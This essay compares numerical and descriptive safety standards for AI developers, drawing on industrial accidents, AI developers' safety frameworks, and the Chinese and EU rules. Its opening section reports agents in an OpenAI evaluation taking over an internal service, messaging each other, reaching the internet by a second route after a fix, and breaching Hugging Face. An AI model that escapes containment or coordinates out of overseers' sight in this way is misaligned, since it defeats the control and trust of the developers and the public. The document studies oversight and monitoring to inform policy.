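The usual proxy for learning from near misses is the share of follow-up actions that staff complete. At BP's Texas City refinery, the share of process safety actions completed fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, below a target of 90%. The manager in charge pointed out that the decline followed BP's decision in 2003 to drop the measure from its bonus formula. This is decent evidence that rewarding staff for completing actions can make them complete more, but it doesn't show that they completed them well. Staff at the refinery also marked an analysis of where to place the trailers as complete without properly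 analysing the danger.

OpenAI would have scored well on completion in early July. On 5 July it found that agents had taken over an internal service and took the service offline the same day. Within another day it had closed the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to the service's maker. It resumed testing on 7 July, and on 8 July agents got onto the internet again by a different route. The company had fixed the flaw quickly, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that agents were passing messages to each other, or why it mattered.

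An assessor should check whether the same kind of incident happens again, and whether the fix addressed the cause. METR wants independent researchers to investigate such causes. According to The Decoder, they would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a regulator could not require one for every odd log entry. Developers can also learn from each other's mistakes, as Anthropic did when it searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. BP, by contrast, did not act on the main lessons of a British investigation into incidents at its own refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, and many of the same failings contributed to the Texas City explosion.

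### Keeping the people who understand the system

BP cut the central training staff at Texas City from 28 to eight. Operators had no simulator for practising rare and dangerous tasks, such as starting up a unit. A headcount would at least have revealed the staff cut, but headcounts are less useful when only two or three people understand a system. If a safety team of 40 loses two members in a year, it still has a high retention rate of 95%, but those two could be the only people who knew how the monitor worked.

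An incident drill with the best expert absent and unreachable is a simple test of whether a developer's knowledge depends on one person. The developer passes if the remaining staff can work out what an agent did. Regulators need to pass a similar test. The CSB found that only a limited number of the workplace regulator's inspectors had the training to examine a complex plant like Texas City.

### How far better measurement goes

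Supporters of numerical targets can reply that most of these examples use badly chosen numbers. BP chose to rely on injury counts, but it also counted leaks and other releases of hazardous material, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In late 2004, consultants surveyed 1,080 employees at Texas City and interviewed 112. Their January 2005 report described an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". A regulator that had set limits on leaks and surveyed the staff would have had good reason to intervene before the explosion in March.

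This is a strong reply, and the accident investigators partly agreed. When the CSB published its findings, it called on BP to use new indicators of safety performance, improve incident reporting, and appoint a board member with expertise in process safety. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* quotes the board's 2025 review, which lists developing and tracking such indicators among the industry's advances. People are therefore wrong to cite Texas City as proof that safety can't be measured.

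But BP already had these warnings. The site's managers presented the main survey findings and the poor completion rate to senior executives in February 2005. BP lacked the ability to act on unwelcome information when doing so conflicted with production and budget goals. A legal limit on leaks might have forced it to act. A survey could not do this reliably, because how honestly people answer depends partly on whether the results have consequences. The site's leader had commissioned the BP survey to learn the "brutal facts". If an AI developer needs a good survey score to release a model, employees who own shares in the company have a reason to describe their workplace favorably.

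Numerical targets are more useful for some capacities than for others. Halting is largely measurable if the test includes finding every copy. Notification is easy to time if the law defines discovery and requires proof that the message arrived. A regulator could measure honest reporting by comparing reports with logs, if it trusts the logs.

A developer can measure detection by replaying old incidents through its monitor. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company expanded this system after the incident, when it knew what to look for. A replay also doesn't measure whether staff will believe an alert and act on it, and the staff who received the 27 June alert decided not to stop the evaluation.

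There is even a way to estimate the number of hazards that nobody has listed. Two teams search for hazards independently. If they find a and b hazards, with c in common, the estimated total is

a × b / c.

Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30, and the teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The method assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find, and that one team finding a hazard doesn't make the other more likely to find it. Hazards that are hard for anyone to imagine break the first assumption and make the estimate too low. If Anthropic and Irregular had each listed hazards in the spring, both would probably have left out the internet connection, since both believed it did not exist. The estimate is still useful as a minimum, and if it shows that many hazards remain, the teams should certainly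 keep looking.

The authority of safety staff is the hardest capacity to measure. By the earlier calculation for drills, an assessor needs 59 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that something works at least 95% of the time. If safety staff seriously challenge a valuable project three times a year, observing 59 challenges would take almost 20 years, and most of the people involved would have left by then. Staged challenges don't help much, because a manager who overrules safety staff to save a launch worth billions of dollars would have no reason to overrule them in an exercise.

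### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test each side's claim with records that developers already keep. They could collect 60 months of records from several developers, of which 20 months came just before a serious incident and 40 did not, and remove anything written after the incidents. One group of assessors would see only numbers, such as alert times, stopping times, completion rates and survey scores. Another group would see the same numbers along with meeting minutes, emails and investigators' notes from those months. Each group would try to identify the 20 months that came just before an incident.

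A group that guessed would get about seven right. If both groups got 15 right, the minutes and emails would have added nothing, and supporters of capacity standards would have to accept that good indicators capture most of what matters. If the group with only numbers got eight and the other got 15, a regulator that relied on numbers alone would be missing most of the warnings that careful readers could find. If both groups did badly, as the experts did before Davis-Besse, neither form of requirement would deserve much confidence as a predictor of trouble.

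The experiment would require developers to hand over embarrassing documents, and they may not have had 20 serious incidents. Researchers could add near misses, such as the events of May and June at OpenAI. The experiment also depends on someone having written the warnings down. If a developer's staff are afraid to report problems, the minutes may look as reassuring as the numbers, and an assessor would learn more by talking to them.

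## Can an outsider judge a descriptive standard?

Two assessors can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a developer meets a descriptive standard, because a word like "serious" can have more than one reasonable reading. In a hypothetical drill, an agent copies 200 customer files into a folder it has no permission to use. The monitor raises an alarm, and staff stop the agent 25 minutes later, before any file leaves the company. The adequate level sketched earlier requires the developer to halt an agent "before serious damage follows". One assessor passes the developer because no customer lost anything. Another fails it because anyone with access to the folder could have read the files during those 25 minutes.

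Supporters of numerical targets expect developers to routinely choose whichever reasonable reading of a descriptive standard lets them pass, so that in practice developers judge their own compliance. An assessor who disagrees has to defend her reading against the company's lawyers, who only need to find another expert who reads the standard their way. A regulator that expects to lose such cases may stop bringing them. California can already fine a developer for violating its own safety framework, but according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

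Nobody seems to have published a proper test of how often assessors of AI developers agree. The evidence comes from people who have graded developers' policies, a company that rewrote its own policy, and two attempts in other fields to judge safety against descriptive standards.

### Grading twelve safety frameworks

SaferAI's researchers graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs itself. On each criterion, a framework could get one of seven marks from 0% to 100%, each defined in words. For example, 25% means that the framework partially addresses the criterion, and 50% that it does so moderately. The grading was therefore a small trial of what an outsider would have to do under a capacity standard. Weighted totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

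Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Meta did best with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither the risk nor the harm, so no outsider could tell whether the company had exceeded its limit.

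The result is weaker evidence against descriptive standards than it looks, because the score combines several criteria and some of them require probabilities. Meta got 75% for describing the outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, but 10% for stating its tolerance as a probability and a severity. Almost no company got any credit for explaining how it had set its limits. A grader who thought a good description was enough would have put Meta near the top of the scale.

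Descriptions also scored well where developers had written precise ones. Anthropic got 90% for promising staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the complaint concerned the official in charge. OpenAI got 90% for a board committee that can review management's decisions and a board that can reverse them. Neither promise contains a number, and an assessor could check both by reading the procedures and talking to a few employees. A company that matched the best mark on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. SaferAI suggests that developers can borrow governance practices from banking or nuclear power, while good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, some of the vagueness about risk tolerance comes from not knowing how to analyse the risk, rather than from evasion.

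SaferAI graded only the published frameworks, so a careless company that writes well can outscore a careful one that publishes little. xAI, for instance, had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a new model. The graders also checked only whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good, so a capability threshold set far too high would still have earned credit. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. A regulator would probably not let assessors grade a policy they had worked on.

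### Where the graders disagree

An earlier rubric by Alaga and colleagues (2024) had seven broad criteria, each graded from A to F. SaferAI used narrower criteria because a word like "robustness" doesn't specify what a company has to do. It still acknowledges that the boundary between "partially" and "moderately" is not always sharp and that reasonable evaluators might disagree. One researcher first marked three of the four areas, and another marked the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This review probably improved the scores, but it can't show how closely two people marking independently would have agreed, because the reviewers had already seen the first marks.

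Better evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, which compared the frameworks of five of the twelve developers. Two of its findings seem to conflict with SaferAI's. The institute reports that xAI set a numerical limit under which its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But SaferAI found that no developer had specified a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, and gave a minimum refusal rate as an example of what was missing. The institute also found that Meta had no indicators of how well its safeguards must work, while SaferAI gave Meta 75% for its security indicators.

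The two groups may have classified the same passages differently. The institute, for example, listed xAI's limit under risk tolerance. But these specialists disagreed about whether a number was there, and if a developer faced a fine for lacking a threshold, the case would depend on how the passage was classified.

Overall rankings differ too. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI attributes the difference to other raters also counting safety research and model cards. That explanation is plausible, and a regulator could easily remove this source of disagreement by specifying which evidence counts.

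The institute's comparison also shows that a numerical target can be easy to check but set a weak requirement. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability, with no numerical threshold or measurable criterion. xAI set a maximum dishonesty rate of one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Anyone with the test can check that, but a model that lies 49% of the time would pass. Anthropic's standard is much more demanding, but an outsider would find it much harder to judge whether the company had met it.

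### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The October 2024 revision and two more in 2025 kept this structure.

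By May 2025 the policy contained few numbers. It specified how often Anthropic would test its models, measured in time and computing power. According to the Future of Life Institute, only one capability threshold, for AI that does AI research, had a quantitative benchmark. The institute also said that Anthropic preferred the flexibility of "affirmative cases", or reasoned arguments, to tests approved by its board.

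The most important thing that version 3.0 dropped, in February 2026, was Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did, not a number. In place of hard commitments, Anthropic (2026) set public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it would "openly grade". It also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

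Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found its capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended. Governments had been slower to act than Anthropic had hoped. One company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels alone, and Anthropic cited RAND's view that the top level of protection against theft is not currently possible. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

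Anthropic's staff had written the thresholds and had full access to the models, but they still couldn't tell whether some models had crossed them. This is strong evidence for the critics of descriptive standards, since an outsider would presumably do worse. But a numerical target would not have removed the doubt, which was about what the test results meant for real attacks. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure. A regulator could write the same default into a rule, so that an assessor wouldn't have to be certain.

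The obvious objection to version 3.0 is that the threat of a pause gave the old policy its force. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the people behind the policy recalls that the first goal of such policies was to "create forcing functions" for developers. A company that can't train its next model without a certain safeguard has a good reason to build the safeguard quickly. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic misses a public goal under version 3.0, it only has to give itself a bad grade. But the old policy also had a loophole. It said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, and SaferAI reports concerns that such clauses could let standards fall across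 the industry.

Some of the new goals are easier to grade than others. Outsiders could tell whether Anthropic had launched the "moonshot" security research projects it promised. Anthropic also wants a method of attacking its own systems that surpasses the combined contributions of hundreds of outside bug hunters, which someone could judge roughly by comparing the flaws each found. But almost any effort would meet the goal of implementing "a number of systematic measures" to make its model Claude follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

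Outside reviewers could help judge a descriptive standard. The older policy provided for a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Version 3.0 requires outside experts to review the company's reasoning and decisions in public, with little or no redaction. This is an improvement, although Anthropic appoints the experts and the requirement applies only in certain circumstances. In February it applied to none of Anthropic's models, and the company was running pilots.

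Outsiders also have to keep up with revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July, so SaferAI's grades of version 2.2 are five versions out of date. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing the changes in several versions. SaferAI found that two other companies had weakened their frameworks in 2025 without clear justification.

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
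|---|---|---|
| **Google DeepMind:** AI that speeds up AI research | Progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| **Google DeepMind:** who oversees the policy | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| **xAI:** outside tests of safeguards | A commitment to have them | No commitment |
| **xAI:** telling law enforcement | "Immediately" | "May notify" |

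Google DeepMind removed a number in the first row and changed only the wording in the other three. A careful reader comparing both versions could spot all four changes. It is evidently easier to judge whether a description has become weaker than whether it was ever strong enough, so a regulator could require developers to explain every change.

### The FDA's attempt to certify good organisations

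In July 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a trial of something close to a capacity standard. Companies that make medical software update it often, and the agency's usual review of each product was too slow to keep up. The FDA planned to appraise the company itself. If a company showed a "culture of quality and organizational excellence" and kept monitoring its products in use, the agency could review each of its new products more briefly.

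The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes a trial that was too small to show whether this works. Nine companies took part, because US federal agencies need special approval to collect the same information from ten or more. Few of their products were eligible. The FDA could not require information beyond what existing law demanded, and it struggled to develop a consistent method from what the companies volunteered. It concluded that the approach was not practical without new legislation.

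The FDA set no criteria before the trial's first appraisals of organisations because it didn't want to restrict the design too early, and the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. The agency concluded that it would have to define in advance what an appraisal covers, and suggested using specially trained teams to make appraisals repeatable.

The FDA also found that a company's written procedures were less informative than the measurements it used to run its business, such as complaints, defects and how often it had to withdraw a software release. It collected 250 such measures from several sources, then distinguished levels of maturity in how companies used them. A company at the first level could show that it followed its documented procedures. One at the next level could identify the measurements it used to support safety, and one at the highest could point to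 specific cases where a measurement had led it to improve a product. An assessor can ask for those cases and check them, so this is a good example of a descriptive scale that an outsider can apply.

The length of an assessor's report also mattered when FDA staff tried using appraisals in place of some of the usual paperwork for products the agency had already reviewed. Staff could work with a one-line statement that the company had passed, or with a detailed report. Medium-length summaries were the worst, and raised more questions than they answered, particularly for reviewers with little experience of the appraisals.

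The FDA found that even a good appraisal could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products, and that these reviews were especially valuable for riskier or novel products. For AI, this suggests that a developer's good record at investigating incidents is a poor reason to skip testing its next agent.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case that took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the official review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

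Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, described what had gone wrong in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The defence ministry had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody at the base where the Nimrods flew had helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The safety case had left 40% of the risks open or not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

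The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The review's executive summary concludes that the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise" (reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

This is the most serious evidence against relying on an assessor's judgement, though ambiguous wording was not the main problem. An assessor who had gone through the risks one by one would probably have noticed that two in five were unresolved. According to Haddon-Cave, audits of military safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance. Years earlier, a former railway inspector had made the same complaint to an inquiry into the rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. He said auditors would "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground, and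 thought they might lack the skill to do more. Anthropic used to limit outside reviews to procedure, which would have led to the same kind of audit.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases invaluable. He recommended that they be short and easy to understand, that the people who fly and maintain the aircraft have a major role in writing them, and that the military stop outsourcing them. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would look for dangers instead of arguing that the aircraft was safe. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to a presentation by the MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator formed in 2010. The MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases, now has a chapter on common mistakes that draws on the Nimrod.

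His advice to write safety cases in-house is compatible with the demand for independent assessors of AI developers, because writing a safety case and judging it are different jobs. The on-call engineers who respond when an agent misbehaves know things that a consultant doesn't, so they should help to write the case. Somebody with no stake in the release should then decide whether the case is good enough.

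### How to make verdicts more consistent

Supporters of capacity standards can reply that most of these failures have known remedies. The FDA's first appraisals lacked criteria, so a regulator should publish a description of each level, including the weak one, before assessing anyone. The standard should also name the evidence that each level requires. A developer that refuses an unannounced drill, or has no logs for the night of an incident, would then fail on a plain fact. A penalty based on that fact would be much easier to uphold than one that depends on the meaning of "adequate".

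Assessors should watch the drills themselves. If two of them see an agent copy 200 files, they won't argue about what happened. They can still disagree about whether it was serious, but the regulator can settle that once and publish the answer, for example that copying customer files to an unauthorised place counts as serious damage even if the files stay inside the company. Later assessors would follow that decision, and developers would know about it before their own drills. After a few dozen decisions, "serious" would have a fairly definite meaning.

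At least two assessors should grade each developer separately and record their grades before discussing them. SaferAI's reviewers saw each other's grades, which is fine for producing one set of scores but hides how much the scores depend on who graded. When two grades differ, a third assessor can decide, and the stricter grade should apply until then.

Published reasons let outsiders check the assessors too. The FDA's experience suggests that these reasons should be detailed, because a short summary would not be enough. SaferAI has published its reasoning for all 780 of its marks, so readers can see that Meta lost points for not giving probabilities. Developers would have to accept this kind of publicity, but none of the twelve frameworks commits the company to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

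### How much agreement would be enough

The share of cases in which two assessors agree can be misleading. Suppose each of them passes 90% of developers. Even if they graded at random, they would agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance).

Kappa is 0 if the assessors agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The table shows what different rates of agreement would mean for developers if each assessor fails one developer in ten.

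| Cases in which they agree | Kappa | Chance that the second assessor confirms a fail | Developers that fail if one fail is enough | Developers that fail if both must fail them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.17 | 25% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 0.72 | 75% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| 98% | 0.89 | 90% | 11% | 9% |

If two assessors agree 85% of the time, there is a three in four chance that an honest second assessor would pass a developer that the first one failed, so no penalty would survive many appeals. The number of developers that fail would also depend mostly on how the regulator combines the two verdicts. A rule that fails a developer if either assessor does would fail seven times as many as a rule that requires both. At 98% agreement, the two rules would fail similar numbers.

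A regulator couldn't quickly measure from its ordinary work how often a second assessor would confirm a fail. With a dozen developers and eight abilities to grade, each assessor would give about ten fails a year. If the second assessor confirmed nine of the ten, the true rate could be from about 55% to almost 100%. Researchers could get an answer sooner by compiling several hundred dossiers from real drills and incidents, removing the names, and having pairs of assessors grade them blind. If one assessor failed 100 dossiers and the other independently failed 90 of the same ones, the true rate would probably be between 82% and 95%.

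A result like that would rebut the objection that the verdict depends on who gives it. If the second assessor confirmed fewer than half of the fails, a regulator should not base fines on such verdicts, but could still use them to decide which developers to inspect.

Assessors can also agree and be wrong, like the people who all thought the Nimrod was safe. To catch such shared mistakes, some of the dossiers should contain a planted flaw, such as a risk that the developer listed but never dealt with, or an alert that staff dismissed without checking.

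The numerical version of the requirement should be tested the same way. The two teams in each pair would separately write drills for the same monitors and decide which monitors meet the 99% target. If the teams disagree as often as the assessors do, disagreement between assessors is no reason to prefer the numerical target.

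## What China and the European Union have written

Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company has to show that at least 90% of the chatbot's answers to a set of test questions are acceptable. The European Union lets companies that release much more capable models decide what level of risk is unacceptable, but they then have to convince officials that their models stay below it. Most of the Chinese provisions are descriptive, and the European ones include some strict deadlines, but the two regimes probably come closest to a real comparison between numerical targets and descriptive standards for AI.

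### The Chinese figures

China's July 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require a safety assessment of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, specifies what to assess. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, this gave the assessment a clear benchmark. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect that November (Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025)).

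Both versions treat an answer as acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of the state and promoting terrorism. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, and seven violate personal rights such as privacy. The last two are gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, which matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice.

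| Subject | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful or "unhealthy" material in a data source | Reject the source if above 5% | Same |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 96% acceptable in a sample of 4,000 items | Same, for each type of data (appendix) |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 98% acceptable in a sample of 10% of the data | Same, for each type of data (appendix) |
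| Question bank for testing answers | At least 2,000 questions, recommended | Same, covering every language and type of output (appendix) |
| Acceptable answers | At least 90% of 1,000, in separate checks by people, keywords and a classifier | At least 90%; sample of 1,000, checked by people and by software (appendix) |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500, recommended; refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 | Same (appendix) |
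| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500, recommended; refuse at most 5% of a sample of 300 | Same (appendix) |
| Users who keep entering unlawful material | Act after three times in a row or five times in a day | The provider sets the number |

The sample sizes are minimums. Training data must pass at a higher rate when software checks it than when people do, presumably because keywords and classifiers miss some bad material and so make the sample look cleaner than it is.

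The numbers hardly changed between the two versions, but the 2025 standard keeps only two of the table's figures in its main text, the 5% limit and the 90% pass rate. It moves the rest to an appendix "for reference". It also replaces the rule on persistent users with one that lets each provider choose and announce its own limit. According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* (2024), an earlier draft, from October 2023, was harsher on data sources and required providers to blacklist any source above 5%.

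The whole standard is also formally "recommended", according to a catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025). It has practical force because officials can use it to judge a service during the filing process.

### How a provider shows that it complies

Under the 2024 document, a provider can assess itself or hire someone else to do it. It marks every provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", attaches evidence, and submits the report when it files the service with the authorities. If the provider assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report.

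A provider that doesn't meet a provision can explain, with proof, that it achieved the same safety in another way, or set out a plan to meet the requirement later. The assessment report then concludes that the service partially meets the requirements. TC260 doesn't specify what the authorities should do with such a service, so they have to decide the consequences of failing a requirement even when it sets an exact pass rate.

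The 2025 appendix is more like an inspector's manual, listing for each provision what to examine, what the assessor should find and when to record a failure. Some of this amounts to a small capacity standard. To check the staff who monitor a service, for example, the assessor reads the staffing records, judges whether there are enough staff for the size of the service, and interviews them to see if they understand their duties. Those duties are modest, mainly following national policy and analysing complaints.

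The 5% limit on refusing ordinary questions blocks the easiest way to game the 90% pass rate, which is to build a chatbot that refuses every question and so never gives an unacceptable answer. The questions used to test this limit have to cover China's political system, history and culture, among other subjects, which stops a provider from making its chatbot refuse everything near a sensitive topic.

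The test of answers is easier to game because the provider writes the question bank and can also build the classifier that grades the answers. The Standardization Administration of China suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but neither version requires the provider to keep the final test questions separate from those used for training. Officials could avoid this problem by bringing their own questions, and both documents are meant for the authorities as well as providers.

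Companies also helped to write their own rules, with Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek among the drafting organisations in 2025. Their involvement probably made the tests more practical, and may have made the pass marks easier to reach. In a note to its English translation, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the "cutthroat competition" in the Chinese industry.

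### What a single pass rate hides

Besides being subject to sampling error, the 90% pass rate applies to all 31 risks together, so a model can pass while failing some of them completely. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on promoting terrorism. A model that answered all 50 unacceptably and everything else acceptably would score about 97.5%. It could fail completely on three risks with 50 questions each and still score 92.5%. For risks to people's health, the bank needs only 20 questions, so failing all of them would lower the score by one percentage point.

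The refusal test has the same gap. A bank of 500 questions that a model should refuse may contain only 20, or 4%, on a given risk such as terrorism. A model that answered all 20 but refused the rest would have a refusal rate of about 96% and would usually pass.

A minimum score for each risk would fix most of this with little extra work. Suppose the assessor asked 30 questions on each of the 31 risks, 930 in all, and required at least 24 acceptable answers on each risk. A model that answers acceptably 95% of the time on every risk would meet all 31 minimums about 98% of the time. A model that fails half the questions on any one risk would almost never pass. The provider would have to write more questions for the 14 risks that now need only 20, but the sample would be slightly smaller than the current one.

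Separate minimums wouldn't help with dangers that aren't on the list. In 2024 TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of generative AI for making malware or biological and chemical weapons. It set no test for these, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. An assessor could still mark down an answer that explains how to make a weapon, under the headings on national security or unlawful content. But that would only test whether the chatbot answers a particular question, not how much the model could help a determined person who got round its refusals.

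The tests would also miss the failure in the running example, an agent acting outside its scope, because they assess only what a model writes. An agent could delete a customer's files and then describe the deletion accurately without violating any of the 31 categories. Both versions define a generative AI service as one offered to the public, so they don't cover an agent that a developer uses only internally.

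The 2025 standard requires emergency measures for models, regular security audits and checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). These requirements come closer to the abilities a developer needs. But the assessor mostly checks that documents and records exist, and the standard requires no test of whether staff can halt an agent, trace an incident to their own system or stop a launch that worries them.

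### "Appropriate" levels in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It sets no numerical threshold, but requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods of measurement.

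A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, narrows the meaning of "appropriate" a little by tying it to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Under the recital, the provider should also declare the expected performance in the instructions for use (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*), so the number comes from the provider. If a provider declares that its screening software is 92% accurate, a regulator still has to judge whether that is good enough for deciding who gets a job interview.

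This wording lets the requirement rise without an amendment. If comparable products reach 97%, the regulator can argue that 92% is no longer appropriate. But a provider whose software wrongly rejects many applicants can also defend it by pointing out that no comparable product does better.

Researchers also have to settle what some of the terms mean. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) examine the difficulty of putting these provisions into practice, and hope to bring the legal terms closer to those of machine-learning research. A test of robustness might measure how a system copes with random noise, unfamiliar data or deliberate attack. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a standard for robustness has to specify which kind it covers.

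Frontier models come under a different part of the Act. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly those large enough to affect society as a whole, and can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Article 56 of the EU AI Act says such a code should contain commitments or measures, "including key performance indicators as appropriate", which left the drafters free to include no indicators. Participants report their results against any indicators in the code, which must take account of differences in size between companies (EU AI Act (2024)). These indicators measure how fully a developer carries out a commitment. They need not measure how high a risk is or how well a safeguard works, as the key risk and control indicators in earlier sections do.

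### The rise and fall of the performance indicators

Independent experts chaired the working groups that wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In the first draft, from November 2024, they were still deliberating over the indicators and described the text as light in detail (European Commission). The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out on 19 December with "preliminary examples", some of which appear below.

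| What the developer would have measured | Target |
|---|---|
| Identified risks for which it defines an unacceptable level | 100% |
| Model evaluations for the highest risk level that are state of the art | 80% |
| Evaluations in a model report with high validity | 75% |
| Evaluations for the highest risk level that someone has reproduced | 50% |
| Engineering hours spent drawing out a model's abilities in tests for the highest risks, relative to its largest non-safety project | 75% |
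| Research hours spent on exploratory safety work | 10% |
| Licensees that report usable evidence about the highest risks | 50% |

The indicators in the draft's sections on safety frameworks, model reports and risk assessment measured paperwork, effort and the quality of tests. None of them limited how dangerous a model could be or how often a safeguard could fail. A developer could have met every target in the table and still released a model that helps people build weapons, although its evaluations would probably have revealed the danger before release.

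Some of the percentages also depended on judgement. The drafters defined a state-of-the-art evaluation as one whose method most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best available. A developer and a regulator could disagree about whether an evaluation met that definition, however precisely they calculated the percentage.

Other targets gave developers the wrong incentive. A developer that runs 12 evaluations for its highest risk level, eight of them state of the art, scores 67%, which is below the target. If it drops two of the weaker evaluations, its score rises to 80%, although it then knows less about its model. The target for licensees made even less sense, because licensees have little to report when a model causes no trouble.

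The 10% target for exploratory work was one of the better ones. Developers use exploratory work to find dangers that nobody has listed, and those under commercial pressure are likely to do too little of it. Like any resource target, this one needed careful definitions, but it would at least have revealed a developer that did almost no exploratory work. The target was 0% for small and medium-sized companies and for those that only release open-source models.

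The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, dated 11 March 2025, removed the indicators. The chairs wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and that readers should not expect indicators in the final text. Less than three months earlier, they had said that the indicators had gaps because time was short, and that they expected to add detail.

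The chairs said they had concentrated on streamlining and simplifying the Code after receiving 336 submissions on the second draft, and this is the best-supported explanation for the reversal. Their drafting plan doesn't explain it further. The indicators' weaknesses may also have contributed, since several fitted poorly with the principle, set out in both drafts, of avoiding unnecessary proxy measures and making the provisions hard to circumvent.

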